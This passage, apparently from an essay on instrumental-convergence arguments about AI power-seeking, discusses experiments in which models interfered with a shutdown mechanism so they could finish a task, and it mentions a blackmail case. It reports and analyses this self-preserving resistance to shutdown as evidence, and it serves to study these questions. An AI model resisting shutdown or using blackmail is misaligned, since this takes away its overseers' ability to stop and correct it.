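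Models that interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task did more than generate text, which is all that Boudry said was happening in the blackmail case. LeCun's claim that machines will want domination only if people hardwire it holds up better, because nothing in the shutdown experiment suggests that the models sought domination. They avoided an interruption that would have kept them from finishing a task, as the instrumental argument predicts.

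Training that rewards finished tasks could instead have produced a narrow habit of removing obstacles, with no general tendency to gather power. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the same models seek extra access or resources in ordinary work, where nothing threatens to stop them.

How much this counts against premise 5 depends on what "seek power" means. If it means wanting to rank above others and control them, the shutdown experiment isn't evidence of it. If it includes avoiding interruption because that helps with a task, some AI systems have already done it in tests, without any history of competing for mates.
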